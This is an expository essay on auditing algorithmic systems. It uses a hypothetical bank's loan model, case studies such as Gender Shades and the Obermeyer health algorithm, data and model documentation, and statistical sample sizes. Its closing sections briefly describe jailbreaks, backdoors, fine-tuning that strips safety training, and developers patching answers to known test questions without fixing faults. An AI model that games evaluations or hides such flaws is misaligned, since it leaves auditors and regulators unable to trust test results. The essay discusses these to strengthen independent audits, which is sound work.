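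None of the five would work well on the bank. It does not publish its code, and a fictitious applicant would need an income and a credit history that pass checks. Real customers may not want to share their finances with researchers, and Sandvig and colleagues rule out user audits for financial transactions on privacy grounds. An outsider who did not save last year's results also usually cannot recover them. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a later work also called *Auditing Algorithms*, point out that the content algorithms select for users changes constantly and is short-lived.

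Sandvig and colleagues end by calling for "regulation toward auditability". They mainly mean legal exceptions for audits in the public interest, guidelines that sometimes let researchers break a platform's terms, and money for an "algorithm observatory". These measures would help outsiders test systems, but none would require the bank to keep a decision log.

### Gender Shades

Outsiders have had more success with products that anyone can query. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a face in a photograph as male or female. They first examined two existing collections of test photographs and found that 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people in them had lighter skin. So they assembled a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland,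 Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers combined into "lighter" and "darker". They evaluated the software in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

| Company | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
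| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the problem is not visible in the overall rates, as expected from the first premise. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the portraits but accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the errors. To check whether poor photographs caused this, Buolamwini and Gebru examined the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern persisted, and every error that Microsoft's software made on these portraits involved a darker-skinned woman.

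The researchers could not establish why the errors occurred. None of the companies' documentation mentioned the training data, so the researchers could only suggest that darker skin was associated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were less common in those data. They lacked the probabilities behind the labels, so they could not calculate how the error rates would change if a company moved its threshold for calling a face male. They tested the software on official portraits, which could not show how often it failed on customers' own pictures. They also could not tell whether a company had already known about the gap.

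By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions of their software, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women. IBM later stopped producing facial recognition software, and Microsoft announced it would retire gender classification in 2023, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer distributes the portraits because EU data protection law now covers many of them. It decided to release the software's original responses instead.

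Gender Shades refutes a strong version of the third premise, because three companies improved products after an audit they had done nothing to prepare for. But the audit was possible only because the companies had built a public interface for their customers, and the bank's model has none. Without the saved responses, nobody outside the companies could now recheck the 2017 figures. A weaker version of the premise still holds: outsiders can often measure a disparity in a system they can query, but they can seldom establish its cause or find out how the system treated real people in the past.

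That weaker premise is enough to justify building for audit from the start. The bank could add a test interface in the system's fifth year, but it could not then create a reliable log of the first four. An auditor also could not much trust managers' reasons for a design choice if the managers wrote them down only after someone had complained.

### Why disclosing the code is not enough

Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Requiring developers to publish it, much as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with sorting criteria, would be simpler than building systems for audit. But even experts cannot reliably predict from code how a program will behave on every input, and the published program may not be the one that made the decision. If a program draws random numbers, as a visa lottery does,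 nobody can rerun it to confirm a result unless the operator fixed and recorded those numbers. Disclosure is unnecessary because an operator can use cryptographic methods, which a later section explains, to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule.

Publishing an algorithm's code does not always settle what it does. Sandvig and colleagues describe how expert programmers publicly disagreed about what one published part of the news site Reddit's ranking algorithm did. The investigators made progress by feeding data into the algorithm and watching the results. Reddit also keeps a small part of the code secret, because spammers could use it to manipulate votes.

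A machine-learning system has two programs to disclose, as Hauer, Krafft and Zweig explain in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence systems*. One trains the model, and the other applies the trained model to new cases. The training program usually omits the settings the engineers chose and the measures of quality and fairness they used to judge the result. Even the order of the training data can change the model. An auditor with both programs might still not know why the engineers preferred this model to another. Hauer and colleagues also argue that reading code is usually unnecessary, since an auditor can submit artificial cases and observe the decisions.

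Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), make the broader objection that people can see a system without understanding it or being able to govern it. An organisation can hide an important fact among masses of trivial ones, and a system may change after outsiders have inspected it. Even people who understand what they see may have no power over the operator. This objection would defeat a proposal that offered only disclosure.

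Auditability also requires evidence that someone can check and a party able to act on the result. Hauer and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor explains and justifies its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. For the bank, the forum might be a financial supervisor. Documents about the model help the bank explain its conduct, and a test interface lets the supervisor question the bank's claims. These tools address the objection about understanding better than the one about power, because engineers can build the interface but can't give the supervisor the authority to fine the bank.

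### Does transparency build trust?

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence also calls transparency "key to building and maintaining citizen's trust", and trust is the most frequently referenced reason in the survey by Jobin and colleagues. Experiments only partly support the claim that transparency builds trust.

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec varied what students on an online course were told about the algorithm that computed their grades from peer assessments. Students whose grade was lower than they expected trusted the system more if they got an explanation, but too much information eroded that trust. Transparency made no difference to students who got the grade they expected. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen compared two forms of transparency in scenarios about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision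 affected trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, and the effects differed between the scenarios.

More trust is not always desirable, either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model worked did not follow its predictions more closely than the others did. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

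Schilke and Reimann ran thirteen experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025) and found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who did not. The experiments concern disclosing that AI was used, not how a system works, so they bear only indirectly on auditability. Still, they show that an organisation may lose trust by being candid, which is a reason not to make disclosure voluntary.

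All four studies varied what people learned about AI or its use, not whether an independent auditor had checked a system. They therefore do not test the expert group's other suggestion, that evaluation by auditors can help laypeople accept the technology. An audit that exposes a faulty model ought to reduce trust in it anyway. The three premises are a better argument for auditability because they hold whether or not the public feels reassured.

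### From a value to a specification

The instruction "be accountable" is too vague for the engineers who build the bank's system. In its draft, the expert group drew on the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel's method for turning values into design requirements. The first step, described in *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024), is to settle what the value means, because different meanings lead to different designs. For example, a health app should collect as little data as possible if privacy means secrecy, but if privacy means control, the app needs a screen where users choose who sees which data and a database that records their choices.

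The next step is to translate the value into norms, which state what respecting it involves in a particular setting, and the norms into design requirements. Van de Poel calls the resulting structure a values hierarchy. For the bank, accountability could have Bovens's meaning, that the bank must justify its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it. Four norms might follow, each with a requirement and a test that the system can fail:

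| Norm | Design requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The bank can account for every refusal | The system logs the inputs, model version, score and any officer's change before it sends the letter | An auditor draws 50 refusals from the previous year and reproduces all 50 scores |
| Outsiders can question the bank's claims | A separate interface scores invented applications with the model in use | An auditor submits 1,000 pairs that differ only in postcode and receives every score within a day |
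| The bank can justify its design | Engineers cannot release a model without a dated reason for each input and for the refusal threshold | An auditor picks five inputs and finds reasons that predate the release |
| The bank can correct what an audit finds | The system can list every decision that a given model version influenced | In a drill, staff identify all customers refused under version 3 within two days |

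The numbers are examples, but some numbers like them are necessary. In its checklist, the expert group asks whether "a traceability mechanism" is in place to make the system auditable. The group also lists what the documentation should cover, such as how the developer gathered and selected the training data. But a manager could still answer yes by pointing to records that nobody has ever tried to use.

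Designers can also work through the hierarchy from the bottom up. Van de Poel suggests taking an existing requirement and asking what purpose it serves. If the bank's engineers delete log entries after 90 days, the purpose might be to lower storage costs. The bank would then have to decide whether the saving justifies failing the first test in the table.

Sometimes auditability conflicts with another moral value. The bank's log contains customers' incomes and debts, so privacy is a reason to delete it early. Van de Poel describes several ways to handle such conflicts. The bank could set a minimum standard for each value, for example by keeping entries for six years but letting only named auditors read them. It could reinterpret privacy as control over who sees the data, which does not require early deletion. Or it could look for a new design that eases the conflict, such as replacing names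 with codes and storing the key elsewhere.

Cost also limits which of these measures are worth building in. Hauer and colleagues classify transparency and inspection measures as low-cost or high-cost so that regulators can judge which are proportionate. A small lender might reasonably keep the log and the written reasons but let an auditor run test cases on its premises instead of building a separate interface.

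But no specification can anticipate every question. Van de Poel warns that new values may emerge and old ones may acquire new meanings after a product's release, so he asks designers to keep monitoring the product. Five years from now, an auditor might ask whether the bank's model disadvantages people who have taken parental leave, which the application form never recorded. If the bank has kept its inputs and old model versions, and not just the results of its own fairness tests, the auditor could recruit former applicants, ask them about their leave and rerun their applications with different employment histories.

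## What must be disclosed about the data?

In a footnote to its 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence defines "auditable" as open to both an IT audit of the algorithm and "a procedural audit of the data supply chain". A procedural audit traces what people did to the data between their origin and the model. At the invented bank, customers typed their incomes into a form, branch staff corrected some entries, a collections department decided which late payers had defaulted, and engineers turned the results into a training file. The training file alone would not show what any of these people had changed or left out.

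### What the auditor needs

The footnote does not list the necessary documents. Elsewhere in the draft, the group advises developers to keep a record of the data they feed into a system and to take care when they divide data for training and testing. An auditor of the loan-scoring model would need more than that:

| What the bank discloses | What the auditor can then check |
|---|---|
| The source and legal basis of each type of data | Whether contracts and customer notices allow the bank to train a model on it |
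| How staff collected and labelled the records | Whether two people who follow the written instructions give 100 sample files the same labels |
| The target variable, which is the outcome the model learns to predict | Whether it matches what the bank says it wants to know |
| The number of records from each group | Whether any group is too small for the model's error rate on it to mean much |
| Cleaning rules and exclusions | Whether the excluded customers differ from the rest |
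| The split between training and test data | Whether the same customers appear in both |
| Later changes, with dates | Which data each version of the model learned from |

Checking the split between training and test data can conflict with privacy. If a customer's loan from 2017 is in the training data and her loan from 2021 is in the test data, the model has already learned something about her, and the test overstates its performance. The expert group therefore wants developers to anonymise data in a way that still lets them keep each person's records together. Developers could do this by replacing customer numbers with codes instead of deleting them.

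### A datasheet for the loan data

Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, and her colleagues proposed a standard form for this kind of information in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a sheet that describes its characteristics and recommended uses. Their form has questions under seven headings. The people who create a dataset are supposed to answer them by hand, because the questions are also meant to make them notice problems. For the loan data, the answers might include these:

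| Heading | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| Motivation | To estimate the risk of default on personal loans |
| Composition | 200,000 loans from 2016 to 2022, of which 10,000 ended in default; no refused applicants |
| Collection | Customers stated their income; staff checked the payslips of employees |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Engineers removed another 12,000 loans with no recorded income; a loan counts as a default once a payment is 90 days late, unless the branch manager allowed more time |
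| Uses | Personal loans only, not mortgages or business loans |
| Distribution | Not public; auditors may read the data at the bank |
| Maintenance | Engineers add new loans each January and keep old versions for six years |

The fourth answer should worry an auditor. If 7,000 of the 12,000 removed loans went to self-employed people, the model would have learned about the self-employed mostly from those with tidy paperwork. The exception for extra time is worse, because two customers who paid equally late can have different labels. If managers were more lenient with long-standing customers, the model would overestimate how reliable those customers are. The auditor could use the payment ledger to relabel every loan under the 90-day rule alone, retrain the model and see how many scores change.

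A datasheet is the bank's own account of its data. An auditor can use it to decide where to look, but she needs the raw records to confirm that engineers removed 12,000 loans and not 20,000.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A target variable can be precise and well documented but wrong for its purpose. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019). US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

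The algorithm in the study computes each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. At the hospital where the researchers worked, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The researchers obtained the records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, for the years 2013 to 2015. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. They had no contact with the developer until they finished.

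They first compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The researchers then made the same comparison for costs and found almost no gap. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and white patients had costs of $4,995. The algorithm's target was cost, so an auditor who tested it only against that target would have passed it.

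The problem was that the developer had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending, as was usual in the industry, but health systems read the result as a measure of need. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because less money went to their care, an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were.

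To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on a random two-thirds of their data, changing only the target. They tested the models on the remaining third and looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk:

| Target variable | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
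|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each of the three targets is a defensible way to choose patients, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last.

The study's most quoted result is larger: removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients who qualify automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. To get that figure, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which is not available to any algorithm in advance. The figure therefore measures how large the bias was, and the table is a better guide to what a new target can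 achieve.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score level, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each level.

After the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

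This audit needed every part of the file. The researchers found the gap from the scores and later diagnoses, but without the target variable they could only have guessed at its cause. They also needed each patient's race, which the algorithm never used, and took it from the hospital's records. A deployer that deletes such data because its model does not use them would make this kind of audit impossible.

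The result also shows that the expert group's draft is only partly right to reassure readers that large datasets dilute human errors because correct actions usually outnumber them. This is true of random errors, but the gap in spending was always in the same direction, so it remained in a dataset of 3.7 million people.

Obermeyer and colleagues name credit scoring as another field where the target reflects inequality, because the outcomes these models predict depend on income, and therefore on disparities in employment and pay. Replacing the target would not be as easy a remedy here, because the bank does want to know who will default.

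### What developers of large models disclose

The hospital's algorithm learned from insurance claims, which have a fairly standard form. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, learn from text and images that developers gather from much of the web, buy from publishers, collect from users or generate with other models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which rose by almost ten points on average.

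The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Data were among the weakest areas:

- On how they acquired their data, the companies met an average of 31 per cent of the indicators. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals.
- On the properties of the data, such as size and mix of languages, the average was 15 per cent, the lowest for any topic. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, met none of the five indicators. Without IBM, the average would be about 8 per cent.
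- No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests it uses to advertise the model's abilities. This is the problem of the bank's repeat customers on a much larger scale.

These scores probably overstate how well the companies can be audited. For most types of source, the index covers only the five largest, and it records whether a company disclosed something, not whether an outsider confirmed it.

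The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and has since fallen sharply, partly because the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators the same and made several of the others stricter. Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs and other companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's own summary, 30 per cent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. The finding that companies are opaque about their data is the only one that has hardly changed in three editions.

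Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Yet IBM met every data indicator, so disclosure is possible despite the pressure.

Even a developer willing to disclose where its data came from may not know. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. On popular hosting sites, more than 70 per cent of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. A developer who copied this information into a datasheet in good faith would often mislead an auditor.

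In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the same initiative examined 14,000 web domains that feed widely used training datasets. Within one year, website owners closed off more than a quarter of the most actively maintained sources in one of these datasets, C4, through the files that list which pages automated crawlers should avoid. An auditor therefore needs to know when a developer copied a page, because the owner may have permitted copying in 2022 and forbidden it in 2024.

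### Public summaries in Europe and California

The European Union and California now require developers to publish some of this information. Neither rule would cover the bank's scoring model, because the European one applies to general-purpose models and the Californian one to generative AI, which produces content such as text or images.

The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a template for it. The developer gives the approximate size of the data and describes each kind of source: public datasets, licensed and other private data, pages from the web, user data and synthetic data. For web pages, it lists the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content it took from them, with a lower requirement for small companies. It must also describe how it respected copyright holders' objections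 and removed illegal content. It doesn't have to list individual works.

The index offers little evidence on how well companies comply, because the models it covers were on the market before this duty began in August 2025. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, but mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models, not about data.

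California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post documentation on their websites before they release a generative system, or a substantial modification of one, to Californians (California Civil Code, section 3111). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the law's twelve topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, whether they contain personal information or protected works, how the developer cleaned them and when it collected them. Developers may give estimates for datasets that keep changing. The list does not cover the split between training and test data or the representation of different groups, and LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the law requires no reporting on bias.

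Companies have complied by describing their data in general terms. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. An auditor could not tell from it which data went into a particular model. xAI's disclosure also names only broad groups.

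xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California in December 2025. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continues. As Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports, he found that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and Popular AI found no published decision ten days later, so the duty remains in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes experts' fear that a broad ruling could undermine disclosure laws across the United States.

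### Too coarse to audit, or too revealing to publish?

Neither summary would support most of the checks in the first table. An illustrator who suspects that xAI trained its chatbot Grok on her drawings might learn from a Californian summary that a source was in use during a given period, but not whether it included her drawings. According to the law firm ECJ, legislators replaced an earlier requirement for a "description of each dataset" with a "high-level summary", partly because detailed disclosures might let competitors infer a developer's exact data. The firm doubts that one collective summary would serve the law's purpose, since a list of sources need not show which company supplied which dataset. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) adds that the law never defines "high-level".

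California defends the law by arguing that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from, but are too general to expose trade secrets. This defence makes the weakness hard to avoid, because the more general a summary is, the less an auditor can do with it. A summary still has some value as a public commitment. If a developer states that it used no personal information and a leaked file shows otherwise, the state can pursue the developer for making a false statement.

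Publishing all the data would often be worse. The bank's file contains the debts of 200,000 customers, and a foundation model's training data can include copyrighted books and the personal details of people who never agreed to their use. Obermeyer and colleagues faced the same problem with medical records. They published their code and an artificial dataset that imitates the real one, which lets others follow the analysis but cannot prove what happened to real patients. Confirmation came from the developer's own data, which did not have to be published.

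So the objection to full release is sound, but it does not rule out confidential access for auditors. Few developers of large models offer anything close to such access. Two of the index's indicators are direct third-party access to the training data and a description detailed enough for outsiders to recreate the data. At least 11 of the 13 companies meet neither.

Even a detailed list may be incomplete. In a copyright case against Meta, the company listed nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as the ones it had used for training. The judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. As with the refusals missing from the bank's log, an auditor would have to compare the list with other records, such as download logs, storage inventories and payments to publishers.

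## What must be disclosed about the model?

An auditor who has read every record in the bank's training file still does not know how the model scores anyone. Cen and Alur point out that developers can get very different models from the same data, depending on the model type, the settings and even the parameters' starting values. So the auditor needs access to the model itself. The bank could give her anything from a short description to its whole development archive, and that choice determines which questions she can answer.

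### Levels of access

Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022), in *Algorithm Auditing*, distinguish seven levels of access and name a typical application for each:

| Level | What the auditor gets | Typical application |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Documents and checklists, but no use of the model | Sales forecasting |
| 2. Model | Answers to queries with invented inputs | Cybersecurity |
| 3. Input data | Answers to queries with the developer's real inputs | Recruitment |
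| 4. Outcomes | Real inputs, the model's predictions and what actually happened | Credit scoring |
| 5. Parameter control | The ability to adjust the model without knowing its type or objective | Facial recognition |
| 6. Learning goal | The training procedure and objective, so that she can retrain the model | Algorithmic trading |
| 7. White box | Everything the developer knows about the system | Self-driving vehicles |

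If the bank hands over only documents, the auditor can find out which inputs the model uses, what the bank intends it for and how well it did in the bank's own tests. She might notice an input the law forbids, or a test that left out an age group. But she cannot tell whether the documents are accurate.

An auditor can gather her own evidence by querying the deployed system. The model always gives the same inputs the same score, so if two invented applications differ only in postcode and only one passes, she has proof that a postcode can decide a case. But the website returns only decisions. If the second postcode raises the estimated risk from 6 to 9 per cent, both applications stay below the 10 per cent threshold and pass, so she sees no effect.

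If the interface also returns the estimated probability, she sees the three-point difference immediately. With the bank's past applications and repayment records, she can also compare predicted with actual defaults. This access is roughly level 4, where Koshiyama and colleagues place credit scoring. She still does not know why the bank uses postcodes, or how the model treats kinds of applicant she has not thought of.

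The parameters let the auditor work out how the model would treat applicants nobody has tested it on. In a simple model that gives each input a weight, a weight of zero for postcode proves that the postcode field never affects a score. If each additional year in the current job lowers the estimated risk, the auditor can calculate that the model would assign almost no risk to an applicant with 99 years in the job, whatever the applicant's debts. But the parameters do not show whether the system ever receives such an application.

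An auditor might find a fault in a loan-scoring model by reading its training code and internal test results. The code might show that a line enters 99 whenever an applicant's years in the job are missing, and the test results might show that an engineer reported the problem in 2023 and a manager postponed the repair. Even with these records, she can't tell how loan officers use the scores or whether the code she was given produced the model in use. A later section discusses the second problem.

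Cen and Alur describe a design choice that an audit of this kind might have caught. Around 2017, one of the objectives in Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

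*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) ranks access to the model from black-box (queries only) through grey-box (some internal information) to white-box (all of the model's internals). It treats documents, code, training data and internal test results as a separate kind of access, called "outside-the-box". This scheme fits the bank better than a single ranking, because neither kind of access includes the other. The documents could explain the refusal threshold, which the parameters cannot, but they would not let an auditor check any individual score.

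The terms "white-box" and "grey-box" are not yet standard. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) as a white-box technique, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts some fine-tuning as grey-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do, not just name the category of access.

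### Model cards

The best-known format for documenting a model is the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). In it, the developer states who built the model, which uses are intended and which are out of scope, what data it was trained and evaluated on, how it performed, and what users should be careful about.

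The card also reports performance by group and by combinations of groups, which the companies in *Gender Shades* had not done. The bank's card might state that, of past borrowers who repaid, the model would have refused 8 per cent of those over 50 and 15 per cent of those under 30. An auditor with the test data and the model could recompute both figures.

Many published cards lack such figures. Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for a 2024 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Developers filled in the section on training most often and neglected the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. An auditor most needs the sections on limitations and evaluation, because she can learn from them where the model is likely to fail and what the developer has already tested.

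Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, publish longer documents called system cards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that system cards vary widely in how they describe outside testing. They often omit details of the method, and some do not name the evaluators, so readers can't judge how thoroughly anyone looked for problems.

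### How many decisions does an auditor need?

An auditor can start comparing two groups of applicants by calculating the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group. If the bank approves 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. In US employment law, a ratio below four-fifths is a traditional warning sign, so the bank would be exactly at that threshold.

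A ratio from a handful of decisions could be due to chance. The number of decisions the auditor needs from each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. For the bank, n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 per group.

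The answer depends on the approval rates as well as the ratio:

| Approval rates | Impact ratio | Decisions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 385 |
| 60% and 50% | 0.83 | 385 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | about 3,200 |
| 50% and 48% | 0.96 | about 9,800 |

The auditor therefore needs a much longer log to test for the same ratio when a lender approves few people. Measuring a gap precisely also takes more data than detecting it. If she examined 385 decisions per group and observed approval rates of exactly 50 and 40 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the impact ratio would run from about 0.68 to 0.94. She could conclude that the approval rates differ, but not whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8.

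The auditor also has to set her standard of proof in advance. Cen and Alur note that New York City's rules for auditing hiring software require enough historical data for a statistically significant result, but do not explain how to assess significance. With 200 decisions per group, a gap between 50 and 40 per cent is significant at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level, so two auditors using different levels could reach opposite conclusions from the same log.

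Even a significant gap does not show its cause, since applicants in one group may, for example, have more debt. The auditor can investigate the cause with paired queries that differ in only one attribute.

### Why rare failures call for internal evidence

Some failures are so serious that an auditor wants to know whether they happen even once in 10,000 cases. If each query fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent when p = 0.0001. So n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 queries with no failures. If one query fails, she needs about 47,000 queries in total to support the same claim.

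The bank's interface could answer 30,000 queries in a few hours. Testing an AI agent is more expensive. If each test is a long task that costs 10 dollars, 30,000 tests cost 300,000 dollars. The result may not be very reassuring either, because a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day could meet this standard and still fail up to 1,000 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the queries resemble real use. Suppose one application in 50,000 leaves years in the job blank, and the bank's software fills in 99. In a random sample of 30,000 applications, the auditor has a 55 per cent chance of seeing no such case. If she invents her own applications and always completes the field, she will never see one, however many she submits. If she had the code, she could find the faulty line in an afternoon.

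Internal evidence also makes some measurements more efficient. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each possible next token has a probability. Suppose a dangerous answer begins with a token that has a probability of 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who sees only finished answers would need 10,000 attempts on average to see it once, but one with access to the probabilities could read the figure after a single query. Charnock and colleagues make the general point that such access lets evaluators estimate performance directly, without repeated sampling.

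A developer may also have run millions of tests and collected complaints from users. An external auditor cannot reproduce all of that, but she can rerun a sample of the tests to see whether the developer reported them honestly.

### The case against black-box audits

Rare failures are one of several reasons why Casper and colleagues think queries are not enough. AI systems have too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators choose the ones they think relevant and may miss problems they did not imagine. Black-box tests are also unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that circumvent a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour).

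Evaluators who see only outputs also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, they may not know whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. When evaluators find a fault, they learn little about how to repair it.

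White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune the model and search for harmful inputs using gradients. Developers train models to withhold harmful knowledge, but Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid most of this training. An auditor can therefore fine-tune the model to check whether that knowledge remains. Gradients show how a small change in the input would affect the output. Many black-box attacks only estimate them, which takes many more queries.

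Their example of flattery shows how white-box evidence could support the conclusion that a model doesn't have a given problem. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to users' political views. If she can only query the chatbot, her only evidence that it doesn't is examples of answers it didn't adapt. With white-box access, she can train a simple classifier to guess from the model's internal activity whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers this way. But a better classifier might succeed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are still imperfect.

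Casper and colleagues also argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it can give regulators and the public unjustified confidence. Whether it does depends on how people read the report. An auditor who found no failure in 2,000 queries can usefully report that result, but would mislead readers by saying that the system is safe. Casper and colleagues therefore ask auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used.

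### What queries achieve, and what deeper access costs

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum needed for a meaningful audit. Queries test the particular model that people will use, whereas the same training data and code could produce many different models. An auditor can run the same test on different systems, repeat it after an update, and test situations that have not yet arisen, all without seeing trade secrets. To test human recruiters this way, a firm would have to assemble them all and have them judge invented applications, and they could disguise their preferences.

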